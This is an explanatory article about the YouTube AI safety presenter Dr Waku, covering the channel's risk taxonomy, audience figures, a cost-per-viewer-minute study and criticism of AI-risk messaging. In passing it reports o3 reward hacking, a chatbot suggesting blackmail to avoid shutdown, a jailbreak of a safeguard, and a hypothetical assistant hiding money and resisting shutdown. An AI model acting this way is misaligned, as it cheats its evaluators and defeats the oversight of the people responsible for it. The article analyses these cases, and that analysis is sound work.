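# Dr Waku among YouTube's AI safety educators: audience, reception and influence

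## What the Dr Waku channel says about AI risk

Dr Waku is the pseudonym of a YouTube presenter who has a PhD in computer science and works as an AI research scientist. The channel began in April 2023 and had 28,600 subscribers when Dr Waku marked its second anniversary on 5 April 2025. Dr Waku describes its subject as "how AI will affect all of us and society as a whole", and AI safety is a main theme. The AISafety.com directory *Media channels*, in its version of 11 March 2026, gives nearly the same description and lists interviews with experts alongside the presenter's own talks. The positions described here come from Dr Waku's Bluesky posts between November 2024 and June 2025 and from published descriptions of two podcast appearances, not from the videos.

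AI safety is work on preventing harm from AI systems, whether through unreliable behaviour, misuse or loss of human control. Alignment, one part of that work, means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects, so a permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if everyone survived it.

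Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, though writers set the threshold differently. *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, a script for the animation channel Rational Animations, describes an AGI as able to do whatever a human could do on a computer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for a system that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A superintelligence goes beyond AGI and is far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. *Superintelligence FAQ* defines it more loosely as a mind much more intelligent than any human.

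### Three meanings of AI safety

On 15 March 2025, Dr Waku complained that the term "AI safety" has several confusing meanings and proposed sorting them by where malicious goals come from. Robustness problems involve no malicious goals, while in misuse the goals come from a human and in existential risk they come from the AI.

The AI safety debate is still confusing. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide to the factions for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than the two sides a newcomer might expect. Dr Waku sorts the debate by danger instead of by people, which helps listeners notice when two speakers who both talk about "AI safety" have different worries.

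If an AI assistant that pays a household's bills misreads an invoice and sends £1,000 instead of £100, the fault is one of robustness, because nobody meant the family harm. If a thief steals the login and tells the assistant to empty the account, the case is misuse, because the harmful goal is the thief's. In a third case, training has left the assistant with its own goal of keeping the balance as high as possible, so it hides bills from the family and moves the money out of their reach when they try to switch it off. This case belongs in Dr Waku's existential category because the goal is the AI's own, even though the only harm so far is that one family has lost its electricity.

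Sorting AI risks by cause has a longer history in the research literature. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified systems by whether they became dangerous before or after release, and by whether the cause was deliberate action, a mistake, the environment or the system's own self-modification. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of existing risk classifications, started from this taxonomy in developing its own causal scheme, partly because it was simple and other researchers cited it often.

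The closest match to Dr Waku's version appeared a month after the post, when Shah and colleagues also asked "which actor, if any, has bad intent". They ask because different culprits call for different defences. When there is no adversary, the developer relies mostly on ordinary safety engineering such as testing. Against a malicious user, the developer restricts access to dangerous capabilities and watches for attempts to reach them. Against a misaligned system, the developer tries to train better goals into it and, in case that fails, also treats it like an untrusted insider in a company. In the household example, a spending limit would catch the misread invoice and slow down the thief, but an assistant with the goal of keeping the money might look for a way around it.

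Dr Waku's labels are less consistent than the idea behind them. "Robustness" and "misuse" refer to causes of harm, but "existential risk" refers to its scale. Using AI to cripple a continent's infrastructure would count as misuse and might do damage on an existential scale, while the bill-hiding assistant has a goal of its own but threatens nobody's survival. "Misalignment", the word Shah and colleagues use, would be a better label than "existential risk".

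### Whether a dangerous AI needs malice

The word "malicious" is more misleading than the labels. According to the usual alignment argument, an AI can be extremely dangerous without any wish to hurt anyone. Developers can specify what they want only roughly, so a trained system may end up with a goal slightly different from the intended one and pursue it competently. Having money and computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. People who notice the error and try to correct it are therefore in the system's way, and if it is capable enough, it will stop them.

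This argument does not require the machine to hate people. Connor Leahy, who heads the AI company Conjecture, made the point about resources in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), a podcast interview. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *AI risk* likewise states that the danger does not depend on the machine becoming conscious or bearing humanity any ill will. Yampolskiy thinks the film plot, in which a machine becomes self-aware and rebels, is probably the least likely path to a dangerous AI. Human malice does matter in his account. He considers a system that somebody made harmful on purpose the hardest to defend against, because its designer can also build in every other kind of fault.

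Read literally, Dr Waku's division puts the bill-hiding assistant under robustness with the misread invoice, because the assistant doesn't intend to harm the family and so has no malicious goal. Yampolskiy's grid similarly puts misaligned goals with software bugs, under mistakes. This grouping hides a practical difference, since testing will usually expose a system that misreads invoices but may not expose one that conceals what it is doing.

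Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a misaligned system as one that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, whether or not it bears any ill will. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a learned instinctive bias and even a model that honestly believes a harmful action to be good. Dr Waku's scheme works equally well if "malicious" means only "harmful to people", which is probably what it means in a post of a few dozen words, but a viewer new to the subject could easily picture the vengeful robot.

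The wording matters in a case that Dr Waku described in an April 2025 thread about tests that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had run on OpenAI's model o3. METR had caught the model attempting "reward hacking", which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. No human had asked for the cheating, the developers had not intended it, and nothing suggests that the model meant anyone harm. The case would count as a robustness fault if risks were divided by whether there was malice, but it would be attributed to the AI if they were divided by who held the unwanted goal.

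Some cases combine human wrongdoing with an AI that pursues a harmful goal. Yampolskiy imagines a malicious hacker who flips a single sign in the objective of a medical system, which then tries to maximise cancer cases instead of curing them. Shah and colleagues describe the reverse, a misaligned AI that recruits a human criminal to smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. They warn that their areas of risk overlap and do not cover everything.

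They also include structural risks, which Dr Waku's three groups leave out. These are harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the damage. For example, thousands of household assistants could bring down a bank by all withdrawing their owners' savings on the same morning, even if each acted sensibly.

| Case | Dr Waku | Shah and colleagues | Yampolskiy |
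|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant misreads an invoice | Robustness | Mistakes | By mistake |
| A thief orders it to empty the account | Misuse | Misuse | On purpose |
| It hides bills to protect the balance | Robustness if "malicious" means ill-willed; existential risk if it means harmful | Misalignment | By mistake |
| Many assistants together cause a bank run | Robustness, for want of a better place | Structural risks | No obvious place |

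Reducing one of Dr Waku's three kinds of risk can also increase another. *Media channels* lists many sources that treat alignment as the central problem, but an assistant that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a thief too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse for this kind of reason. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle, and they look to robustness, methods for controlling systems that may be misaligned, and above all good governance. Dr Waku's categories are still a good first guide to who might be at fault, but they help less in choosing what to do.

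### Reliability, jailbreaks and computing power

Dr Waku's other posts cover all three categories. A June 2025 thread discussed reliability and the idea that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) have a half-life, like radioactive elements. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of work, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5 raised to the power *t/h*, where *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks and about 6% of its four-hour ones. It would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes or less. An agent can therefore perform impressively in a demonstration and still fail often in daily use.

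Dr Waku is pessimistic about misuse. In March 2025 Dr Waku wrote that it is probably impossible to protect a language model completely against jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model ignore its safety rules. Dr Waku's reason is that the developer's instructions and the user's reach the model as text on the same level, so nothing guarantees that the developer's take precedence. Dr Waku had given an example in a post the day before. The AI company Anthropic had reported that 3,000 hours of attempts had failed to break a new safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, but by Dr Waku's account somebody then broke it within three weeks of a public contest.

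The structural argument is strongest against rules that exist only inside the prompt. Shah and colleagues add protections outside it, including separate monitoring systems and limits on who may use a dangerous capability. Anthropic's classifiers were one such outer layer, so the contest supports Dr Waku's caution, but a single breach cannot show that every such layer must fail. Much depends on the word "completely", because a safeguard that takes a skilled attacker weeks to break will stop most people but not necessarily a rich and patient group. Dr Waku discussed well-funded attackers with access to current systems in *Intro to AI Security with Dr Waku*, the third episode of a podcast from ControlAI, a group that campaigns for humanity to stay in control of AI. Dr Waku and the host, Max Winga, also discussed jailbreaks and weaknesses that training itself creates in language models.

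In November 2024 Dr Waku recommended an analysis of why it makes sense to restrict "compute", the processing power used to train AI, rather than something like talent. The general case is that advanced chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, which a government can count and withhold, whereas skilled people move and ideas spread. Counting chips is complicated, though, because some are much more powerful than others. In March 2025 Dr Waku noted that Anthropic would have 400,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips and that about three of them equal one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Those chips are equivalent to roughly 133,000 H100s, so a rule that counted each one as an H100 would overstate their computing power threefold.

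### A faster loop of reasoning

Dr Waku made the broadest claim in the posts on 28 May 2025, writing that AI differs from earlier technologies because it is "another, faster feedback loop of reasoning and intelligence beyond the human brain". Older tools sped up work that people had thought of. If software can form an idea, try it and learn from the result, progress no longer has to wait for human thought at every step.

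Shah and colleagues hold a narrower version of this view. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate scientific research, which would produce more and better AI systems that automate still more of it. Dr Waku has followed the evidence on this, reporting in April 2025 on PaperBench, an OpenAI test in which an AI must reproduce recent AI research from scratch, including the code and experiments. In November 2024, Dr Waku shared a post about a limit on AI agents' performance. They beat human experts at machine-learning engineering in two-hour sprints, but the humans scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours.

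How long such a limit lasts depends on trends, several of which Dr Waku listed on 24 March 2025. Gains from better algorithms were doubling every eight months, and the computing power in use was growing tenfold every two years. Together, an eightfold gain from algorithms and a tenfold increase in computing power would give about eighty times as much effective computing power after two years. The length of task that agents could complete was doubling every seven months. At these rates, the human lead at 32 hours looks unreliable. The trends don't prove that a self-sustaining loop has started, however, because people could still be making the important decisions even if agents complete longer tasks and have more computing power.

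### Jobs, virtual worlds and companions

Much of what Dr Waku discusses has little to do with catastrophe. In Mindblowers' undated podcast episode *Will AI bring us a world of abundance or Cyberpunk?*, Dr Waku and the hosts discussed whether AI leads to plenty or to a high-tech dystopia, and an "automation cliff" in the late 2020s and early 2030s that would change jobs and daily life. They also discussed whether people will leave physical reality for virtual worlds and choose AI friends or romantic partners over human ones. According to the episode's description, Dr Waku explained why addiction to virtual reality and simulations may become normal.

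These subjects do not fit neatly into the three-part division. An employer who replaces staff with software does not necessarily want to harm them, and an AI companion that keeps someone indoors may be working as its makers and its user intended. Both subjects are closest to Shah and colleagues' structural category, which covers harms that come from incentives and culture. Dr Waku's definition of AI safety does not include this category, but the channel's wider subject, the effect of AI on society as a whole, clearly does.

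## Audience size compared with other AI-risk channels

Dr Waku has a small audience compared with the best-known channels on AI risk. The channel had 24,000 subscribers when Dr Waku started a fundraiser on 20 November 2024. By the channel's second anniversary in April 2025, it had 28,600 subscribers and 1.25 million total views, the latest figures available.

The channel gained about 4,600 subscribers between the two posts, growing by roughly 1,000 subscribers, or a little under 4%, a month. Rational Animations, which makes animated films about AI safety and clear thinking, was growing by a smaller percentage. It had 351,000 subscribers on 21 April 2025, up 1.15% in 30 days, according to vidIQ (2025), a service that tracks YouTube channels. That was a gain of about 4,000 subscribers, nearly as many as Dr Waku had gained in four and a half months.

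TheAIGRID, an AI-news channel, is a fairer comparison than Rational Animations, which has had its YouTube account since 2011. TheAIGRID dates from January 2023, three months before Dr Waku's channel. vidIQ's *TheAIGRID YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) lists 348,000 subscribers for it on 15 May 2025, about twelve times Dr Waku's count. TheAIGRID had posted 708 videos by then, nearly six a week, which may explain part of the gap.

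### Format, funding and reach

AI-news channels report and interpret new models, papers and company announcements as they appear, while explainer channels make videos that each teach one idea or argument. Dr Waku's talks on AI and society are closer to explainers, though the channel also includes interviews with experts. The table gives the most recent figure for each channel, so some figures are more than a year apart.

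| Channel | Format | Funding | Latest audience figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Waku | Talks and expert interviews | Sought donations for 2025 | 28,600 subscribers, 1.25 million views (5 April 2025) |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | Technical explainers | Own money at first, then grants | 46.4 million viewer-minutes (about September 2025) |
| Rational Animations | Animated explainers and stories | Grants | 470,000 subscribers, 34.2 million views (17 August 2026) |
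| AI in Context | Documentaries | 80,000 Hours, a careers charity | One video past 10 million views, another past 3 million (undated) |
| Species | Mini-documentaries | Founder's spending, advertising income | Over 300,000 subscribers, one video with 10 million views (April 2026) |
| Siliconversations | Stick-figure explainers | Future of Life Institute, a safety nonprofit | About 2 million views on AI safety (about September 2025) |
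| Doom Debates | Debates and live questions | Donations | No dated figure |
| AI Explained | AI news | No published figure | 423,000 subscribers (May 2026) |
| TheAIGRID | AI news | No published figure | 396,000 subscribers, 67.4 million views (July 2026) |

A single successful video can draw more views than years of regular publishing. 80,000 Hours announced that *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the first full video on the AI in Context channel, had passed 10 million views. That is eight times as many as Dr Waku's whole channel drew in its first two years. Most of those viewers did not need to be subscribers, since YouTube recommends videos to people who have never heard of the channel.

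Species had a hit of the same size, but only on the second attempt. Drew Spartz, who runs the channel, had made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views, as he recounted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). A view count therefore depends on how the video is presented as well as on how many people care about the subject.

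A channel's total views can also include many views of videos unrelated to AI. The most popular Rational Animations video, with 5.5 million views, shows Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation that produces moving patterns from simple rules. It accounts for about a sixth of the 34.2 million views that OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis* reports for the channel. A recent video about what a hundred-year-old horse can teach us about AI had 456,000 views. Dr Waku's total is similarly imperfect as a measure of interest in AI risk, because the channel also covers jobs, virtual worlds and AI companions.

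The news channels depend less on hits. AI Explained drew 3.11 million views from 33 videos in the twelve months to May 2026, by SocialPruf's count, or about 94,000 a video. Its total for the year was five times Dr Waku's yearly average. Its most-watched video of the period, on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, had 200,000 views, and one about when AI models will blackmail people had 111,000, so a safety topic could do better than the channel's average. TheAIGRID has relied on publishing many videos. OutlierKit's *TheAIGRID YouTube channel analysis* lists 975, with an average of 69,200 views. Together they have almost twice as many views as Rational Animations' videos, though TheAIGRID has fewer subscribers.

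Dr Waku's channel is far from the smallest, however. ControlAI, the campaign group on whose podcast Dr Waku appeared, had just over 8,000 views across all videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's April report. The group reached far more people by paying established creators. One episode it sponsored of the science programme SciShow had 1.8 million views, more than Dr Waku's channel had received in two years.

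The channels differ in funding as much as in reach. Doom Debates, on which Liron Shapira argues with guests about extinction risk, seeks donations on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, under the title *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk*. Dr Waku also ran a fundraiser there. In April 2026 Dr Waku's profile listed several small gifts to other people's projects and no incoming grant.

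### Measuring viewer-minutes

Subscriber and view counts do not show how long people watched. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch, working with Austin Chen of Manifund, tried to compare channels by viewing time per dollar in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* He modeled the comparison on GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do with their money. Manifund had an interest in the result because AI safety videos were among its most popular projects and Chen was considering backing more of them.

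The unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give plain viewer-minutes, each of which is one minute of video watched by one person. Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. After talking to creators, he assumed that the average viewer watches 33% of a video, so a 12-minute video with 100,000 views would count as 396,000 viewer-minutes. When creators sent him their own records, he used those instead.

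The other three terms are judgements. Qa is the value of the audience. A person picked at random from the world's population scores 1, and people with more influence, money or talent score higher. Abramovitch expected most channels to fall between 1 and 10. He gave Miles's audience a 12 and Rational Animations' audience a 4.

Qf measures how important a video's message is and how well the video conveys it, relative to Miles's average video, which scores 1. Another video scores 0.5 if an evaluator would trade two minutes of it for one minute of Miles's average video.

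Qm measures, from −1 to 1, how far the evaluator agrees with the message. If an evaluator most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and thinks a call to pause AI is half as good, a video calling for a pause would get 0.5. One calling for the fastest possible AI development would get −1, so every extra viewer would lower its overall score.

Abramovitch counted equipment, editing and other direct spending as costs. He also counted the makers' time at a market salary, even if they were unpaid, reasoning that they could have been earning money elsewhere and that a channel should not look efficient merely because its founder is living on savings. He then subtracted income from advertising and sponsors. On this basis, the first AI in Context video cost about $126,000, of which about $75,000 was staff time. Spartz had spent $100,000 on Species, and a year of his time added another $100,000.

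Abramovitch concluded that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising would buy about 8. Part of the channels' lead comes from the quality adjustment. His first estimate for Miles was 31.6 million viewer-minutes for $1 million, or about 32 per dollar before adjustment, roughly three times the wage figure. The audience weight of 12 raises it to about 380.

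Rational Animations had the most views of the channels Abramovitch compared, although *Media channels* describes Miles's channel as the most popular in AI safety education. Rational Animations ranked only eighth per dollar, with or without the weights. Abramovitch had first added up the grants he could find, mainly $2.785 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, but the studio told him it had spent about $4.4 million. By his account, that was more than all the other channels combined.

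Dr Waku does not appear in the article's text or in the long discussion under its Effective Altruism Forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. A commenter there recalculated the ranking for ten channels, and Dr Waku's is not one of them. The study is still useful for estimating Dr Waku's watch time, but the discussion exposed several problems with its data.

### Disputes over the data

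Miles was among those who corrected the figures. His YouTube records showed 773,130 hours (46.4 million minutes) of watch time, nearly 50% more than the script's estimate. He also put his appearances on Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, at 97.3 million viewer-minutes, and found that he had received only about $300,000 in grants. He estimated that together these changes would make his work 12 to 15 times as cost-effective as the study suggested.

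Miles's correction to his own channel's watch time is reliable because it replaces a guess with recorded data. The rest is more doubtful. Abramovitch reached $1 million by allowing $100,000 a year for ten years of work, including time that Miles had funded himself, so the grant total alone understates the cost. Miles's calculation also omits Computerphile's production costs and the audience it brought.

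Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips as The Inside View, said the viewer-minutes for his TikTok account were too low by a factor of ten. Abramovitch had asked him for watch time but received view counts, and had multiplied these by an average clip length and a share watched. They also disagreed about cost. Trazzi wanted to count only the four weeks covered by a grant ($8,000), whereas Abramovitch counted all thirteen weeks of work at the same weekly rate ($26,000). Trazzi eventually accepted the higher cost for the sake of argument and still got 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18.

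Abramovitch's treatment of the cost was correct, since he had counted other creators' unpaid time too. Trazzi was right about the minutes, where the error was large enough to change a channel's position completely.

Trazzi also objected to the study's figure of 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, pointing out that this was the total for the institute's entire channel. About 12 million of those views came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war, and the podcast had about 1 million. Abramovitch replied that he had meant to cover the whole channel and that the institute had not yet sent its data. He conceded that the estimate had a wide margin of error. His reply does not answer Trazzi's point about cost, because the study's $500,000 figure looked like the cost of a podcast and probably did not cover the films.

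Trazzi also thought 33% was far too high for podcasts. Viewers watched about 40% of a good 12-minute video of his, but an average of 12% of his most popular podcasts. If other podcasts are similar, the study overstated their watch time almost threefold. Abramovitch said he had started to work out separate percentages for different lengths, but stopped when creators began sending him real figures. This was reasonable for the channels that replied, but the ranking then mixed real figures with guesses, and readers could not easily tell which were which.

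Trazzi added that some podcasts had bought views through advertising, so their results partly reflected the price of YouTube advertisements. Abramovitch did not see this as a problem because the costs include advertising spending. His argument holds only if all of that spending is counted and a viewer who arrives through an advertisement is as valuable as one who chose the video. Chen agreed in the discussion that viewers gained through advertising are usually less engaged.

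### The audience weight for Miles

The sharpest disagreement was over the weight of 12 for Miles's audience, three times the weight for Rational Animations. Trazzi argued that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and shows his face on screen, unlike an animation studio. Abramovitch replied that he had asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched or liked, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. Abramovitch thought the weight should, if anything, be higher.

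He met about 46 of the 50 at Mox, an events and working space in San Francisco, or at a social gathering called Taco Tuesday. The other four were acquaintances in AI safety whom he messaged. Abramovitch accepted that this tilted the sample towards San Francisco and AI safety.

A bigger flaw than its location is that the poll shows a certain kind of person knows Miles, while the weight is supposed to describe his viewers. A channel can be well known among San Francisco engineers even if most of its viewers are other kinds of people. To set the weight properly, Abramovitch would have needed to ask the viewers of both Miles and Rational Animations about themselves.

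He argued more convincingly in the same reply that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, which attracts young people who enjoy technical problems and are the most likely to become safety researchers. He also suggested using income as a rough guide to audience value, which would give an average American a score of about 7. By that measure, 12 seems less excessive for a technical audience, but 4 seems low for Rational Animations unless most of its viewers live in poorer countries.

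The ranking also depends heavily on the unit. When the commenter who recalculated it used views per dollar and ignored video length, Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217. AI in Context had 36, Miles 7, Rational Animations 5 and Doom Debates 1. Shapira objected that such comparisons penalise young channels, which spend money on an audience that arrives later. Abramovitch had declined to count future growth because every creator would predict strong growth.

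### A viewer-minute estimate for Dr Waku

The same formula gives a rough figure for Dr Waku. The average length of the channel's videos is unknown, so the following calculation is only an illustration. If the average is 15 minutes and people watch 33%, then 1.25 million views amount to about 6.2 million viewer-minutes:

1,250,000 × 15 × 0.33 ≈ 6.2 million

If the videos averaged 10 minutes, the total would be about 4.1 million, and if they averaged 20 minutes, about 8.3 million. The fairest comparison is with Abramovitch's first estimate for Miles, 31.6 million, because it uses the same 33%. Dr Waku's channel would have had about a fifth of Miles's watch time, or between an eighth and a quarter over this range of lengths. By then Miles had been making videos for about ten years and Dr Waku for two.

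The share of each video watched matters as much as its length. If the script had Miles's views and lengths right, his real total implies that his viewers watched about 48% of each video. Dr Waku's 15-minute estimate would rise to about 9 million at that rate and fall to just over 2 million at the 12% that Trazzi reported for his podcasts. Long interviews could pull Dr Waku's average share towards 12%.

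Other projects have reached totals of this size much faster. Trazzi's TikTok clips got 4.15 million viewer-minutes in thirteen weeks. Another commenter estimated that *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, got about 4.6 million viewer-minutes from 507,000 views, assuming that people watched a third of it.

Adding the quality weights would make the result much less certain. Before the other two weights are applied, Dr Waku's 6.2 million viewer-minutes would become about 25 million with Rational Animations' audience weight of 4, or about 74 million with Miles's weight of 12. A figure per dollar would also require the channel's costs and income, including a fair salary for Dr Waku's time since April 2023.

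## How safety groups, viewers and critics have responded

People who work on AI safety know about Dr Waku's channel but have written almost nothing about it. The clearest signs of recognition are a directory entry and a podcast invitation.

### Recognition within the field

In March 2026, *Media channels* had more than 70 entries, of which 14 were labelled YouTube channels, including Dr Waku's. The directory calls AI in Context's stories thoroughly researched and Siliconversations' explainers entertaining, but Dr Waku's entry only describes the presenter and the subject. The compilers evidently thought the channel would be useful to people learning about AI safety. The entry doesn't show that they checked the channel's accuracy or compared it with channels they left out.

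*What's going on in video in AI Safety these days?* (Messinger, 2025), a list of people and groups making AI safety videos, doesn't mention Dr Waku. Chana Messinger, who works full-time on AI in Context, published the list in September 2025 and updated it in December. The omission reveals little about Dr Waku's reputation, because the list doesn't mention Robert Miles or Rational Animations either. Messinger warned that the section on YouTubers and TikTok creators was incomplete and asked readers what was missing. One reader suggested several French-language channels, which Messinger added, but nobody in the comments suggested Dr Waku.

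ControlAI's podcast invitation is better evidence of approval. Dr Waku was the guest on the third episode, a 51-minute conversation released in July 2025. The first episode featured the group's founder, Andrea Miotti, and Connor Leahy, and the second featured Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher (ControlAI, 2025). By inviting Dr Waku after these guests, ControlAI signalled that it trusted the presenter to explain AI security to the public, but the invitation was not an endorsement of everything on the channel.

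The appearance probably brought Dr Waku few new viewers, since ControlAI's own YouTube channel had a tiny audience. Even a recommendation from someone famous can have only a modest effect. When the YouTube star Hank Green urged people to watch AI in Context's second documentary twice, the team saw no obvious jump in views, although many new subscribers said they had come because of Green.

Dr Waku has also looked for contacts in the field. In November 2024 Dr Waku asked Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours for a place on a list of effective altruism accounts to follow, and suggested a chat about the charity's podcast. A month later Dr Waku publicised an AI security forum in Paris for about 150 experts and invited interested people to get in touch.

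### Money and help for other creators

In November 2024, Dr Waku started a fundraiser on Manifund for the expected costs of making videos in 2025. The amounts requested and received are unknown. Dr Waku's Manifund profile shows no project, but this does not prove that the appeal failed, because a closed or withdrawn project might not appear there.

The profile shows that Dr Waku gave $420 to others in five donations. Two editions of AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers start research, received $300. Another $10 went to a plan for 52 videos and podcasts explaining alignment, and $10 went to the careers charity 80,000 Hours, with a comment that Dr Waku had "benefited greatly" from a call with one of its advisers.

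In March 2025 Dr Waku told would-be creators that they could apply to the Future of Life Institute for funding and offered to collaborate or give tips on long and short videos. The institute's media programme had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. It isn't known whether anyone accepted the offer. If someone did and then built a larger channel, Dr Waku's subscriber count would not reflect that help.

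### Viewers

There appear to be no published reviews or criticism of the channel, and no forum threads about it, but viewers may have given their opinions in the comments under its videos, which are the natural place for them. AI in Context's first documentary had about 35,000 comments on 8.9 million views by December 2025, or about one for every 250 views. At the same rate, Dr Waku's 1.25 million views would have produced about 5,000 comments. On the second anniversary, Dr Waku thanked "everyone who watches and participates in my community", which suggests the channel has at least some regular viewers.

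Comments on AI in Context's videos varied so much that it would be risky to guess what Dr Waku's contain. About 97% of the people who rated its first documentary gave it a thumbs-up, and many comments praised the lighting, the writing or the presenter. Others called the video speculative or alarmist, or objected that language models merely predict text and could never become superintelligent. The second documentary, about offensive output from Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, drew complaints from some that it was too soft on Musk and from others that it was too hard on him. A talk by a computer scientist, such as Dr Waku's, would probably attract different praise and complaints.

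### Criticism of AI-risk messaging

Critics have had much more to say about AI-risk messaging in general. In April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity. These experts argue that such forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world. The newspaper gave no survey figure, so the size of this majority is unclear.

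The argument drew much more attention in September, when AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. One of the posts had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar warnings from others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI.

Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, described a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic. Tenbarge also noted reports that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or a few months at most. Coxon had claimed to have worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total, which a short stay at Anthropic would not contradict. The nine experts counted in Zeteo's headline show that some insiders are afraid, but not how common that fear is among their colleagues or whether it is justified.

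The experts' objection is partly about how fast AI is improving and partly about what would happen if it became very capable. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found most of them too low. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, but AI experts also underestimated progress. This weakens the complaint that people who worry about AI exaggerate its progress. It doesn't directly show whether a very capable system would escape human control and kill people, which the experts dispute most.

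Other critics ask who benefits from the warnings. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, blamed what he called "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's poor opinion of AI. Sacks has an interest in the matter because he recently launched a super PAC to work on AI. Super PACs are American campaign funds that can raise and spend unlimited sums. Similar funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Donald Trump accuse the safety movement of holding back American progress and promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic. Some of the movement's most influential donors were early investors in Anthropic. The company has said that every AI developer, including itself, needs more scrutiny.

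Sacks thinks the warnings hurt the industry. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that stories about rogue AI help AI companies win press coverage and impress investors. Marx considers the companies' environmental damage the greater threat. Both critics could be partly right about the warnings' effect, since a frightening product might attract investors and repel customers. But a warning can be true even if it is profitable, so neither accusation settles how dangerous AI is.

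Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, denied that advocates raise the alarm to help the laboratories, but he saw "a real risk" that many of them are too cosy with AI companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt those companies much. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, said that the money flowing to both camps had polarised the field when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention.

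### Paid partnerships and the safety groups' reply

Questions about motive are most pressing when an advocacy group pays for a video. ControlAI has sponsored several creators, and Max Winga, who interviewed Dr Waku, has advised on the scripts of more than a dozen partnered videos, according to ControlAI's *Max Winga*. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for experienced creators, required them to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, including effects on jobs and possible catastrophe. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three further initiatives to mobilise creators and the music industry. *AISN #83*, an issue of the centre's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), also reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

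Presenters do not necessarily share the views in their sponsored videos. Green accepted ControlAI's sponsorship for an episode of SciShow but told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. He had also done unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction risk. Viewers who saw only the sponsored episode could easily have thought him more worried than he was. Dr Waku has appeared on ControlAI's podcast, but there is no public evidence of Dr Waku making a sponsored video for an advocacy group.

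Some creators are candid about appealing to emotion. Drew Spartz of Species said that telling stories about AI disaster evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". A frightening story will hold people's attention whether or not its argument is sound. Some videos backed by the safety groups explain how researchers measure AI progress or show existing systems behaving unexpectedly, without relying on fear.

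Safety groups reply that the danger is real and that too few people know about it. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* cites top experts who rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war, and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, sees a "massive awareness gap" and says that creators are now a major source of information for the public.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. He expects politicians to act if it becomes so, because they fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. On this view, a video that persuades viewers achieves little unless they also start to treat AI as a priority.

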